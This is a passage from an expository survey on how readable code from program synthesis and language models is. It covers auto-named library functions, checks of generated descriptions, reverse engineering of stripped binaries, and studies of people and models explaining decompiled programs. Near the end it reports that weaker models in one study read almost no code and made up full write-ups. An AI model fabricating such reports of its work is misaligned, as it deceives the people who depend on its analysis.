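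The closest evidence comes from *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), which compared DreamCoder programs for patterned boards with people's descriptions of the same boards. Boards that people could describe compactly in words also tended to have short programs, and this relationship was significantly stronger with the learned library than without it. In one case, a learned function represented the same concept as the phrase "U shape". But the study compared whole programs with whole descriptions, so the relationship could hold even if many individual functions matched nothing anyone said.

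*Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure* (2022) uses a more direct measure, how closely a library's functions co-occur with the words people use. The researchers built those libraries by hand, but the same measure could apply to learned ones.

### When a shorter program is easier to read

Programmers write functions for much the same reason these systems do, and good functions help readers by hiding detail. Ellis and colleagues argue that the five-call sorting program is more interpretable than the 32-call version, which is surely true for someone who already knows the functions it calls.

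The compression objective minimises the amount of text someone would read if they studied every definition once and then read all the programs. In the made-up example, the library reduces this from 37 symbols to 25. But a maintainer who only needs to fix the third program sees h2(x), looks up h2 and then h1, and reads 11 symbols instead of the original seven. A learned library therefore suits people who will work with it for a long time better than someone who opens one file to fix a bug.

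A maintainer can skip a function's definition if the function stands for a familiar concept, has an accurate name and has no hidden exceptions. Once somebody has named h1 "average", maintainers don't need to look up its definition. Naming h2 would help less, because they would still wonder why the 1 was in it.

An unfamiliar function can be worth learning if it comes up often enough. DreamCoder and Stitch favor functions that recur by discarding those that are useful in only one task. Systems based on language models often have no such rule.

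### Libraries that go unused

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked how often two such systems reused what they had learned. LEGO-Prover writes formal mathematical proofs and stores lemmas (intermediate results) for later use. It learned over 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them were included in the prompts for its final, successful attempts. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more. Matching lemmas by name alone raised the number reused to six. TroVE writes Python functions to answer mathematics questions. Its final libraries held 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, it reused two of them, `is_prime` and `is_perfect_square`, in a total of three correct answers.

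The TroVE and LEGO-Prover papers both reported improved accuracy, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested whether reuse was responsible. Given the same number of attempts per question, TroVE did better without reuse in three of the four subjects tested. LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem when it couldn't share lemmas between problems, though this test used just 12 problems. The researchers suggest that the gains came mostly from correcting failed attempts and, in TroVE's case, from taking a majority vote.

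They acknowledge that the mathematics questions may have been too varied for reuse to help, so the results don't show that language models can't learn a useful library. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), calls for comparisons that give every system the same computing budget. Anyone who studied TroVE's library to understand its answers would have found 13 functions that never contributed to another correct answer.

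More recent systems reuse more. *VeriBase* builds a library of code and theorems for software verification. Of 661 successful solutions, 117 explicitly refer to code from the library and 173 refer to its theorems. Both figures are lower bounds. One function, which finds the maximum of a list, came from a task about the number of people in a waiting room. A model later used it in a task about covering intervals, which the model had failed to finish in time without the library. Such a function also helps readers, because it stands for a familiar concept and comes with theorems about its behaviour.

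A system may reuse its library often without benefiting much from it. *LAGO* (2026) reports that a language agent took between 78.8% and 86.4% of its "options" (reusable skills) from its library instead of creating new ones. But it cautions that this measures how often the agent retrieved an option, not whether the option's content helped.

### Turning existing code into shared libraries

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to ordinary Python in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*. They have a language model rewrite several separate programs around a shared library. Among the versions that pass at least as many tests as the original, they keep the one whose library and rewritten programs are most probable according to a language model. They reject minimising length alone, citing the notoriously incomprehensible winning entries in Perl golf, a game of writing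 the shortest possible program.

Scoring code by its probability under a language model, instead of by counting symbols, changes which functions are worth having. Symbol counting gives `h2` and `average` the same score. A language model trained on human code should assign higher probability to conventional names and structures, so the objective rewards familiarity as well as brevity. The model's probabilities only approximate what people find familiar, but they should at least discourage a function like "multiply and add 3" unless the code gives it some context.

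The method shortened solutions to programming-contest problems by about a third, measured in tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). Each library had about ten functions, which were called five times each on average, but 38% of the functions were used only once. A function used only once can't reduce the total number of symbols. It isn't necessarily bad for readers, since programmers often write such functions to name a step.

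When coding agents build several applications together, every application uses some of the shared functions, while others go unused. *Super Library Agent* (2026) lists the library that one simple method produced for eight web applications. All eight used its alert box and its functions for saving and loading data, five used its page footer, and none used a function called `useLocalStorage`. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores a library by whether other agents write correct code with it and how much code they need compared with an expert's version. An agent could score well on both measures without producing a library that people find easy to learn.

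Agents also rewrite functions that already exist. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents a series of programming tasks and told them which existing functions to reuse. The best configuration failed to reuse 24.3% of the suitable functions in the repository and 13.6% of those it had written in earlier tasks. Configurations that explored more of the repository also tended to reuse more of its functions. But every configuration found and read at least 98.9% of its own earlier functions, and still reused only 67.0% to 86.4% of them. When an agent writes a second version of a function, a maintainer has to work out whether the two do the same thing before changing either.

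## Naming and documenting invented functions automatically

DreamCoder and Stitch number the functions they invent instead of naming them, so a reader has to work out from the code that a function like h1 computes an average. A language model can read the function and some programs that call it, then write a name and a short description, all in seconds. The library then looks like ordinary documented code, even if the names are inaccurate.

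### How LILO names a function

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that works in rounds. OpenAI's Codex model reads a task in English, such as "if there is consonant add s after that", and proposes up to 16 programs for it. A slower enumerative search also tries to solve the tasks. Stitch, a compression tool, then extracts at most ten new functions from the successful programs, and a step called AutoDoc uses GPT-3.5 to name and describe each one.

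AutoDoc gives the model the function's code, the library so far, and up to ten solved tasks that use the function. In the string-editing programs, for example, Stitch found the recurring pattern "a or e or i or o or u" and numbered it fn_42. AutoDoc named it `vowel_regex` (a regex is a pattern for matching text). Because AutoDoc handles the functions in order, later names can build on earlier ones. The code of fn_51 contains "not vowel_regex", and AutoDoc named that function `replace_consonant_with_substring`. The English task descriptions helped the model choose these names because they already used the words "vowel" and "consonant".

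### What the names improved

Grand and colleagues tested LILO on editing strings (500 test tasks), answering questions about scenes of coloured objects (103) and drawing figures with a moving pen (111). The table shows the share of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| System | Strings | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| With Stitch's numbered functions | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
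| With the functions named by AutoDoc | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Language model and enumerative search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Full LILO, with names and enumerative search | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

Numbered functions made the model worse at all three kinds of task. Names recovered about 10 of the 23 points lost on strings but brought no gain on drawing. The gain on scenes was only 2.3 points, less than the standard deviation of 8 to 10 points between runs. Even with names, the model did no better than it had without a library. The full system did better, but Grand and colleagues did not test it without AutoDoc, so the names' contribution can't be determined from its results.

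Grand and colleagues also present AutoDoc as a way to make libraries more readable for people, but they report no experiment with human readers. They measured whether names helped a language model solve tasks. A model given a task that involves replacing vowels will do better with a function called `vowel_regex` than with `fn_42`, because the name shares a word with the task. To help the model, a name only has to suggest the right use, but a maintainer also needs it to be accurate in cases the tasks never covered.

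### Mistakes in the generated names

Grand and colleagues found several unclear or incorrect names in the drawing library. AutoDoc called a function that draws polygons `turtle_loop_move_rotate`, which describes its steps but not the result. Another function draws an ordinary polygon whose sides are all two units long, but AutoDoc named it `double_length_loop_move_rotate` and described each pass through the loop as doubling the distance the pen moves. Someone who relied on that description would expect a growing spiral.

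The library for scenes, which they print in full, contains other mistakes. The function `filter_objects_by_material` supposedly returns the objects of "the specified material", but it always returns the metal objects, and the caller can't specify another material.

According to its description, another function, `count_remaining_objects_by_color_and_shape`, counts the objects left after removing those of a given colour and shape. Suppose a scene has two red cubes, a blue cube and five spheres. Removing the red cubes leaves six objects, but the function returns 1 because it counts only the cubes that aren't red. The examples given to AutoDoc included questions such as how many cubes would be left without the red ones, but the description omits the restriction to cubes.

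AutoDoc let the model decline to name a function, but the model never did. People make similar mistakes, as the descriptions of EC2's functions in the previous section show. But a person who is unsure can leave a function unnamed, so readers know to look at the code.

### A name is a claim that nothing enforces

Programming languages don't check whether a function's name describes what it does. A language can reject a function that returns a number where it should return a list, but it will accept a function called `average` that returns the median, and the code will run just as it would under an accurate name.

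The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned about this in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which criticized the "wishful mnemonic". Paine (2009), in a column with the same title as the paper, explains the term as naming something after what you would like the program to do rather than what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's examples, "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", and his warning that a researcher who uses such names may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes a longer extract, in which McDermott suggests calling the program's main loop "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it does part of what the grander name implied.

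Stitch follows that advice by default, since a name like fn_42 doesn't describe what the function does, while AutoDoc gives functions descriptive names. LILO's results show why descriptive names might be useful, because the model had trouble using the numbered functions. But McDermott was writing about programmers, who at least knew what they had intended. AutoDoc has to infer a function's purpose from its code and a few successful uses, and a name can fit all of that evidence and still be wrong.

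LILO's library for scenes contains a good example. AutoDoc named two functions `filter_by_color` and `filter_objects_by_color`, and gave both the same description: "Returns a list of objects in the input list that have the specified color." The first starts with an empty list and adds each object of the right colour. The second works differently. Roughly translated into Python, it is:

```
def filter_objects_by_color(color, objects):
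    result = objects
    for candidate in objects:
        result = [x if x.color == color else candidate
                  for x in result]
    return result
```

This version starts with all the objects and keeps replacing those of the wrong colour with the next candidate. Take a scene with a red cube, a green ball and a blue cone:

| | Looking for green | Looking for yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Start | red, green, blue | red, green, blue |
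| After the red candidate | red, green, red | red, red, red |
| After the green candidate | green, green, green | green, green, green |
| After the blue candidate | green, green, green | blue, blue, blue |

Leaving aside the repeats, the search for green correctly returns the green ball. The function works as long as at least one object has the right colour. But the search for yellow returns the blue cone when it should return nothing. A program that used this function to count the yellow objects would find one.

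AutoDoc was given examples from programs that had solved their tasks. Many of those tasks, such as "find the gray rubber thing", presuppose that the object exists, so the fault doesn't show. A maintainer who saw two functions with identical descriptions might reasonably delete one. If they kept the faulty one, every program that relied on the other would go wrong whenever a colour was missing.

### Writing the name before the code

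Other systems have a language model write named functions from the start. *ReGAL* (Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal, 2024) gives GPT-3.5 a batch of related programs and asks it to rewrite them using shared helper functions. A helper enters the library only if a rewritten program that uses it gives the same result as the original. The resulting library raised the accuracy of CodeLlama-13B, an open model, by 11.5 percentage points on drawing tasks, 26.1 points on questions about dates, and 8.1 points on tasks in a text-based crafting game.

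The check compares the results of whole programs, so it tests a helper only in the ways those programs use it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues give the example of a function called `draw_triangle()` that always draws a small triangle. It passes on every task that needs a small triangle and fails on tasks that need a medium one. ReGAL periodically shows the model which tests a function passed and failed, prompts it for a better version, and deletes functions that keep failing.

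When ReGAL solves a new task, it finds helpers by comparing the task with their names and descriptions, so a badly named function will end up in the wrong programs. This puts some indirect pressure on names to be accurate, but the problem is exposed only if someone tests those programs. The method of Kovačič and colleagues, described earlier, should favour conventional names, but such a name is especially misleading when the function behaves slightly unconventionally.

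*ShapeLib* (Jones, Guerrero and colleagues, 2025) goes further by starting with a person's description of each function. It builds libraries of functions for modelling furniture and other objects out of boxes. A user might ask for a function that makes a ladder-back chair and supply 20 example shapes. A language model turns the request into a name, a list of parameters and a structured description, then writes four versions of the code. The system keeps the version that best reproduces parts of the example shapes, provided it works on at least two of them.

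Jones and colleagues then compared all 28 functions in their libraries with the original requests and found that six, about one in five, departed from them. This happened even though a person had written the descriptions first and the system had tested the code against real examples. The bars of the ladder-back chair should have been square in cross-section, but the code made some of them as deep as the whole chair back. In a base for storage units, a thickness parameter controlled the height of some pieces. Most of the mismatches were small, and they passed the automatic check because it tolerates small geometric errors. This is a rare measurement of how often generated functions match their descriptions, though Jones and colleagues checked their own system and an independent reader might count differently.

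A name that fits a function can also mislead in a particular use of it. In one reconstruction, a trained network used the function `chair_armrest` for two supports behind the seat. The resulting boxes were in roughly the right places, but anyone reading the program would think the chair had arms.

Jones and colleagues tested whether ShapeLib's libraries made shapes easier to edit, but a language model did the editing. Thirteen people compared the results with edits made using ShapeCoder, an earlier system that chooses functions by compression alone, and said ShapeLib's edits matched the request better 73% of the time. They judged pictures of furniture, so the result doesn't show whether people could understand the code.

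### Do machine-written descriptions help people?

Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues tested people's understanding directly in *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (2020). They recruited 45 students and developers, 35 of them undergraduates. Each person read ten Java methods, each with a one-line summary by either a programmer or a neural network, and answered three questions about each, such as what would happen if a particular value changed. Four raters marked the answers from 1 to 5.

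People given human summaries scored 3.52 on average, compared with 3.40 for those given machine summaries, a statistically significant (p = 0.029) but small difference. The analysis appears to treat all 1,100 answers as independent, although they came from only 45 people, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. Nobody answered without a summary, so the experiment can't show whether the machine summaries were better than having no summary.

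Stapleton and colleagues also asked people to rate the summaries. The ratings did not differ significantly between human and machine summaries, and they had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how well people answered the questions. People apparently could not tell which summaries were helping them, which is a reason for caution about self-ratings like those in *EvoMaestro*.

The human summaries sometimes contained information that wasn't in the code. One programmer's comment on a method that copies an object was "begin UML doc", which refers to the project the method belonged to. The machine's summary explained what the method did, which may well be more useful to a newcomer. But neither the machine nor AutoDoc can supply a purpose that someone knows but never wrote down.

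The summaries came from a neural network that predates today's language models and sometimes produced phrases such as "the order of the order by the". Modern models write much better English and make fewer obvious mistakes, so the size of the difference is out of date. In 2024, Daye Nam and colleagues tested a tool that uses a language model to explain code inside a programmer's editor. Their 32 participants completed more tasks with the tool than with web search, but the researchers found no significant improvement in their understanding of the code. This suggests that fluent explanations don't automatically produce understanding. The participants were also reading code that used human concepts, which a model has plenty of words to describe.

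### Three ways to check a description

One way to check a description is to have a second model write a function from it without seeing the code. If the new function and the original give different outputs, the description is probably wrong or incomplete. For `filter_objects_by_color`, a competent model would probably write something like the correct version. Its function and the original would agree on every scene that contains the right colour, so the check would work only if it included a scene without that colour.

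In 2024, Miltiadis Allamanis and colleagues used this kind of round trip to evaluate language models. A model described some code, rebuilt it from the description, and tested whether the new version worked. Models that did well on this also tended to do well on standard programming benchmarks, which supports using the round trip to measure a model's ability. But it doesn't show how often the check catches a false description.

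The round-trip test also favors literal descriptions. A description that recites the code line by line will pass easily but tell the reader nothing new, while a helpful summary that leaves out a minor detail may fail. And if the same model writes both the description and the new code, it may misread an ambiguous phrase the same way twice.

A second check is to use the description to predict what the function will do on new inputs, and then run it. From the description of `double_length_loop_move_rotate`, a reader would predict that a five-sided figure will have sides of increasing length, but running the function once shows that they are all equal. This check comes close to testing what a reader would learn from the description. In 2012, Shin Hwei Tan and colleagues built @tComment, which automates part of this check for Java. The tool reads comments about how a method handles missing values,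 generates random tests and reports any conflicts. It found 29 inconsistencies between comments and code in seven open-source projects, and developers confirmed and fixed five of the 16 that the team had reported.

Random tests can miss rare inputs. If a function fails on one input in a thousand, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing the fault (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and it takes about 3,000 tests to bring that chance down to 5%. Choosing inputs deliberately can work much better. An experienced tester would try an empty list, a list with one item and a colour that doesn't appear in the list, and the last exposes the faulty filter immediately.

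The third check turns the description into a formal property that a tool can test or prove. For the colour filter, one property is that every object in the output has the requested colour, and another is that the output includes every input object of that colour. The faulty filter satisfies the second but not the first. A tool searching for the smallest counterexample would find a scene with one red object and a request for green.

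Language models can write such properties from ordinary comments. Madeline Endres and colleagues reported in 2024 that properties generated this way could catch 64 real historical bugs from a standard Java collection. The theorems in VeriBase's library also give readers machine-checked claims. Someone still has to confirm that the formal property means the same as the English sentence, because a model could translate the sentence incorrectly and then prove the wrong property.

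Some function names are accurate only for certain inputs, and a check of the name would have to include that condition. The function `replace_consonant_with_substring` treats any first character other than a lower-case a, e, i, o or u as a consonant. This is reasonable for the lower-case English words it was built to edit, but the function would also count the A in "Apple" and the 3 in "3rd" as consonants. A description that mentioned the restriction to lower-case English words would be accurate, and a maintainer would know not to use the function on names or dates.

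### When there is no word for the concept

All of these checks assume that somebody can state what the function does. This is easy with vowels, because readers already know what a vowel is and can predict the function's behavior from the word. But nothing limits a compression system to concepts that people have named.

In one such case from LILO's drawing library, a function moves the pen and turns it twice, and AutoDoc named it `pen_forward_rotate_move_pen_forward_rotate`. The name just lists the steps, so it saves the reader almost no effort. AutoDoc also wrote a description, but it incorrectly described the second turn as half of the first. One of the two turns is actually always a half-turn, whatever angle the caller chooses for the other.

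ShapeLib avoids the problem because a person has to request each function in words, but it can't discover a useful part that the user didn't think to describe. A system that is free to invent unfamiliar concepts has to give readers a way to learn them. It could keep a neutral label such as fn_36 and provide an exact definition, a few typical examples and a few surprising ones. If a function is rarely used, it may be better to remove it and put its code back into the programs that call it. Those programs would be longer, but a reader could follow them without learning a concept they may never need again.

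## What reverse engineers can recover from nameless code

Reverse engineers work out what software does from its machine code, usually to study malicious programs, find security flaws or maintain old software whose source code is missing. They often work with stripped binaries, which keep the program's instructions but not its original names and types. Someone reading a program built from functions called fn_36 and fn_42 faces a similar problem, so the experience of reverse engineers gives some idea of how far skill, time and tools can make up for missing names.

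### What compilation removes

A compiler throws away whatever the processor doesn't need. Here is a made-up C function that adds up the cost of a shopping basket:

```
int total_price(struct basket *b) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < b->count; i++)
        total += b->items[i].quantity * b->items[i].price;
    return total;
}
```

A decompiler is a tool that translates machine code back into something like C. From the stripped version of this function, it might produce:

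```
int sub_401136(long a1) {
    int v1 = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < *(int *)a1; i++)
        v1 += *(int *)(*(long *)(a1 + 8) + 8 * i)
            * *(int *)(*(long *)(a1 + 8) + 8 * i + 4);
    return v1;
}
```

The loop and the arithmetic are back, but the function's name is only its address in memory, and the parts of the basket appear as byte offsets. A patient reader can work out that a1 points to a count, that the address of a table comes 8 bytes later, and that each row of the table holds two numbers. The function multiplies the two numbers in each row and adds up the results, but the reader can't tell from the function whether they are quantities and prices or, say, widths and heights.

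According to *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), decompilers can reliably rebuild some of a program's structure, but comments, variable names and programmers' own types are technically impossible to recover. Any name a tool adds is a guess because, as *STRIDE* (2024) explains, names have no direct bearing on how a program runs and so can't be deduced by analyzing the code.

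People can recover the structure completely. *Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 300 successful attempts at "perfect decompilation", which means writing source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original. This check is very strict, but it doesn't test names, so someone could call the function above `total_area` and still pass.

### How experts find their way around

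Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to repeat a recent job while sharing their screens. The original jobs had taken from several hours to several weeks. None had known beforehand how the program was organised, so all started with an overview. Fifteen listed the program's text strings and its calls to outside libraries, which survive stripping and show where to look. For example, someone who wants to know how a program checks its licence can search for the text of the error message and start from the code that displays it.

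The reverse engineers then chose a few functions and scanned them for beacons, details that hint at what the code does. Readers of ordinary code look for beacons too, but with fewer names to go on, the reverse engineers also used clues that other programmers rarely need, such as the shape of a branch or the compiler's choice of instructions. One expert reading a short function in a card game recognized nothing in it until they noticed that it filled a list with the numbers from 0 to 51, which suggested a deck of cards. A variable called `hold`, a poker term, supported the guess, and the expert stopped reading.

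Thirteen of the 16 ran the program under controlled conditions to settle specific questions. Some compared it with a known implementation. One suspected that a function implemented Blowfish encryption, downloaded a public version, and ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the results matched. Nine sometimes read code line by line, but only when it was simple or hard to run. Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way. Fourteen renamed variables as they went, so each discovery made the remaining code easier to read.

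These experts had specific goals, such as finding a flaw or a malicious routine, and stopped once they had reached them. Their success shows that people can answer particular questions about a large nameless program, but not that anyone understood the whole of it.

### How long it takes, and how much they read

In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) measured reading more closely. They gave participants two small programs, compiled from 146 and 207 lines of C, and asked what input would make each one print "Success!!". Participants saw only assembly language and could not run the programs or use a decompiler. An online viewer blurred everything except the block of instructions under the mouse pointer. Of the 95 people who responded to the invitation, 72 solved both problems.

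Experts took 92 minutes on average for the two programs and novices took 340. This gap is partly due to how the researchers defined experts, since they counted anyone who finished within 172 minutes as one. But the gap was similar when people were grouped by how often they said they did this work. Those who said they did it often averaged 86 minutes, and those who said they never did averaged 301.

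An average of 92 minutes for 353 lines is a little under four lines a minute. At that rate a million lines would take one person about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, even if the effort grew no faster than the length. A decompiler would speed this up.

Experts saved time by ignoring some of the code. The two programs contained 155 blocks of instructions, of which 94 mattered to the solution. The median expert never opened 24 blocks, compared with 6 for the median novice. Experts also dismissed about 22% of the blocks after one glance of less than two seconds. They still had to look at most of each program, probably because the programs were so small.

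A block's length was a poor predictor of how long it took to understand. Mantovani and colleagues found 20 blocks that slowed several novices but not the experts, and 16 of these had fewer than six instructions. Some used uncommon instructions, and others required the reader to picture how a data structure was laid out in memory. Like the superoptimized programs discussed earlier, these blocks were hard because of what a reader had to know to understand each line.

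### When only the names are missing

A stripped binary lacks types and comments as well as names, so researchers can't use it to isolate the effect of names. Compiled Java is more useful because it normally keeps class and method names, which researchers can scramble without changing anything else. In 2014, Mariano Ceccato and colleagues reported five controlled experiments in which students from four universities worked on decompiled code from two networked Java programs. Some students had the ordinary code, some had a version with meaningless identifiers, and others had a version with extra branches designed to confuse them.

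Meaningless identifiers did more than the extra branches to stop students from completing tasks that involved changing the program. Renaming is the simpler technique, and it leaves the program's logic unchanged. The result fits the experiments on ordinary source code, in which developers found mistakes faster when names were whole words. But the students worked on only two programs, and professional reverse engineers have more practice working without names.

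### Guessing the missing names

If names matter this much, a tool that restores them could make a large difference. Researchers can produce as much training data for it as they need by compiling programs twice, once with names and once without, and matching the variables in the two versions. A neural network then learns which names programmers tend to use in which contexts.

*DIRE* (2019) describes a system trained on code from 164,632 binaries. It reads decompiled code both as a sequence of words and symbols and as a structure of nested expressions, and it recovered the programmer's exact name for up to 74.3% of variables. Its successor, DIRTY, also predicts types, and recovered 66.4% of names and 75.8% of types. The two systems' scores for names aren't directly comparable, because DIRTY was tested on its own, newer collection of programs, where it outperformed earlier systems. VarBERT was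 trained first to fill in hidden names in ordinary source code and then on decompiled code. Its reported accuracy was as high as 84.15%, according to *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026).

These scores overstate how well the systems recover names, because programs share a lot of code. The same library function can appear in both the training data and the test, and then the system only has to reproduce names it has already seen. DIRE recovered only about a third of the names in functions that were not in its training data.

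*Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) gives examples of how VarBERT, which picks each name from a fixed vocabulary, fails on unfamiliar code. In one function, the correct name for a variable had never appeared in the training data, and VarBERT output `duk_len`, where "duk" refers to an unrelated program. It named another variable `buffer` because programmers often use that name for the first argument of `memset`. A program produced by an enumerator or an evolutionary search may consist mostly of unfamiliar functions, and it has no original names to recover.

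Newer decompilers use language models to rewrite the whole function, producing code that looks much more like a programmer's. *DecompileBench* (2025) reports that reverse engineers question whether the rewritten code still behaves like the original. Testing helps only in part, since *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* notes that a test can't detect a change on a path it never runs. *CODEFUSE-DeBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores decompilers separately on whether the code is readable, compiles and works.

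### Accurate names, unchanged understanding

Most of this research measures how closely the guessed names match the original ones. *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the guesses help people. The team included Jeremy Lacomis, who had led the work on DIRE. They gave 40 people, mostly students with some experience of reverse engineering, four decompiled functions of up to 50 lines and asked two questions about each. For each function, they randomly showed each participant either the plain decompiler output or a version with names and types from DIRTY.

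The names and types DIRTY added made no significant difference to how many questions participants answered correctly or how long they took. Standard measures of similarity to the original names didn't predict how much participants understood. They still preferred DIRTY's variable names to the decompiler's.

On one question, the annotations did harm. Participants had to say which of a function's three arguments was a tree, which was a function to call on each part of the tree, and which was extra data for that second function to use.

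| | Tree | Function to call | Extra data | The line that makes the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decompiler output | a1 | a2 | a3 | `a2(a3, a1)` |
| With DIRTY's names | t | e | cmp | `e(cmp, t)` |

DIRTY correctly inferred that one argument was a function, but gave the name `cmp` (short for "compare") and a matching type to the wrong argument. Almost everyone with the plain output answered correctly, but nearly half of those with DIRTY's names did not. People who got it right said they had checked how the code used each argument, while those who got it wrong had relied on DIRTY's labels.

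The study is a limited test of names. The functions were short, and the printed examples keep their original function names, such as `buffer_append_path_len`, which a fully stripped binary would lack. Someone who already knows that a function joins two file paths learns less from its variable names. DIRTY was also several years old by then. A current language model would probably guess better, but readers would be less likely to suspect its remaining mistakes.

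### Novices, experts and a language model

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied a whole investigation instead of single functions. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs, a server with its own communication protocol and an encrypted file manager. Each program had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines. Participants used a decompiler but could not run the programs. On one program, chosen at random, they could also ask a language model to summarise functions, suggest names or answer questions. They then explained in writing how the program worked, and the researchers marked the explanation out of 8.

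Without the model, experts scored 4.79 on average and novices 3.12. People typically spent more than an hour on each program, and even the experts missed a good deal, though the programs had fewer than 500 lines. To account for speed, the researchers divided each score by the minutes taken. With the model, the novices' rate rose by 98%, from about 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, which was not significantly different from the experts' rate. The experts' rate didn't change significantly.

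The detailed records help explain the difference. Experts with a model were much faster than experts without one on four functions that implement well-known algorithms, such as the text encoding Base64, but took at least three times as long on two functions specific to these programs. The model seems to have helped experts only with the work they already found easy. Novices had more to gain because recognising a standard algorithm isn't easy for them.

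In the study, people who named more functions and variables by hand tended to understand the program better, but names supplied by the model had no such relationship with understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes the reader commit to a theory of what the function does. People may instead name things after they have understood them, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations. The most common useful sequence was to read the model's summary of a function and then rename the function by hand.

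The model could also mislead people. Three participants described a nonexistent flaw in the server after the model suggested it, and they spent far longer than average on the functions involved. But written misunderstandings were equally common with and without the model, at ten each out of 96 explanations.

### Models that analyse the whole program

The models in that study were from GPT-4o's generation, and participants mostly used them on one function at a time. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) gave the same two programs to nine newer models working alone. The models controlled the decompiler and wrote explanations, which a grading model marked out of 7. The grading model agreed with human markers on 94.5% of a sample.

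| | Server | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Other 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Best score among the other six models | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Three models matched the best people and took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the people. Doria and colleagues ranked people by points per minute, so the top ten may include some who had help from a model. They also can't rule out that the programs were in the models' training data, because the source code was public. Even so, the best models can now explain small nameless programs about as well as skilled people.

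In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the weaker models looked at almost nothing and made up a full write-up.

The successful models also read code differently from people. People working on the server usually moved between functions by following the calls, and 86% of their function views were returns to something they had already seen. The models jumped to an unconnected function 82% of the time and rarely went back. Both groups saw more than 90% of the functions. A model can keep everything it has read in its context, the text it can take into account at once, whereas a person has to return to refresh their memory. People also recorded what they learned by renaming things in the decompiler. The best models never renamed anything, so they produced an explanation but didn't make the code itself clearer.

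This way of reading depends on the program fitting into the context. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications were too long even for a million-token context. They didn't test whether a model would understand the programs that did fit, and 26 functions are a small sample to predict from.

One of their experiments shows that names and types help even strong models. When the researchers gave the three best models the original source code instead of decompiled code, the models scored about the same but opened far fewer functions. On the file manager, the share of functions they opened fell from 73% to 33%. Meaningful names apparently let a reader judge from one function what the others do.

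### How far the comparison holds

Reverse engineers usually read programs that a person designed, which gives them a large advantage over someone reading the output of a search. When a decompiler's output showed an infinite loop, an expert in the study by Votipka and colleagues assumed that the decompiler was wrong, because "in programming, no one does anything all that odd". A search, however, will produce odd code whenever that code passes the tests. Someone applying the same rule to Massalin's signum, which subtracts a register from itself to find the sign of a number, might well conclude that the decompiler had made an error.

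Ordinary programs also contain a lot of familiar material. In the marking scheme for the server and the file manager, 5 of the 14 points were for identifying standard algorithms, and both the language models and the people using them did best on that kind of code. A search sometimes rediscovers a standard method, as MAKESPEARE did with comb sort, but readers can't count on that. The packing rule c14 contains no text strings, library calls or known algorithm, so an expert's usual overview would turn up nothing. Herrmann and Pallez had its source code and still had to rely on experiments.

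In other respects, reverse engineers have the harder job. Developers of malicious or commercial software sometimes obscure it on purpose, and in theory they can obscure some programs so well that reading the code reveals little more than running it. Nobody has a reason to obscure a synthesized program unless they want to keep it secret. Its owner also has the specification, the tests and often the record of the search, which reverse engineers rarely get. If the program is too hard to follow, the owner can run the search again with a penalty for complexity or a limit on what each function may do.

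The comparison also depends on how the program was made. Code from a language model usually has conventional names and structure, which give its reader much more to work with than a stripped binary does. But a stripped binary that nobody has tried to obscure is probably easier to understand than a large program from an enumerator or an evolutionary search. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving the same experts a human-written program and one found by search, both meeting the same specification and stripped of names.

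## Readability and maintenance of code written by language models

A language model asked for a whole-number square root function will usually name it something like `integer_sqrt`, call the result `root` and add a comment about the method. The function f does the same calculation with single-letter names and no comment. Because models learn from code that people wrote, their code gives readers beacons and familiar plans, which a blind search would produce only by chance.

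Later training does less to make code readable. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, reports that methods for generating code from a description share functional correctness as their basic reward, which they check by running the code. A clear solution and a muddled one earn the same reward if both pass, as in an evolutionary search. A model's code is therefore likely to look familiar line by line, but there is less reason to expect a program to stay orderly after a model has extended it many times.

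### Short programs

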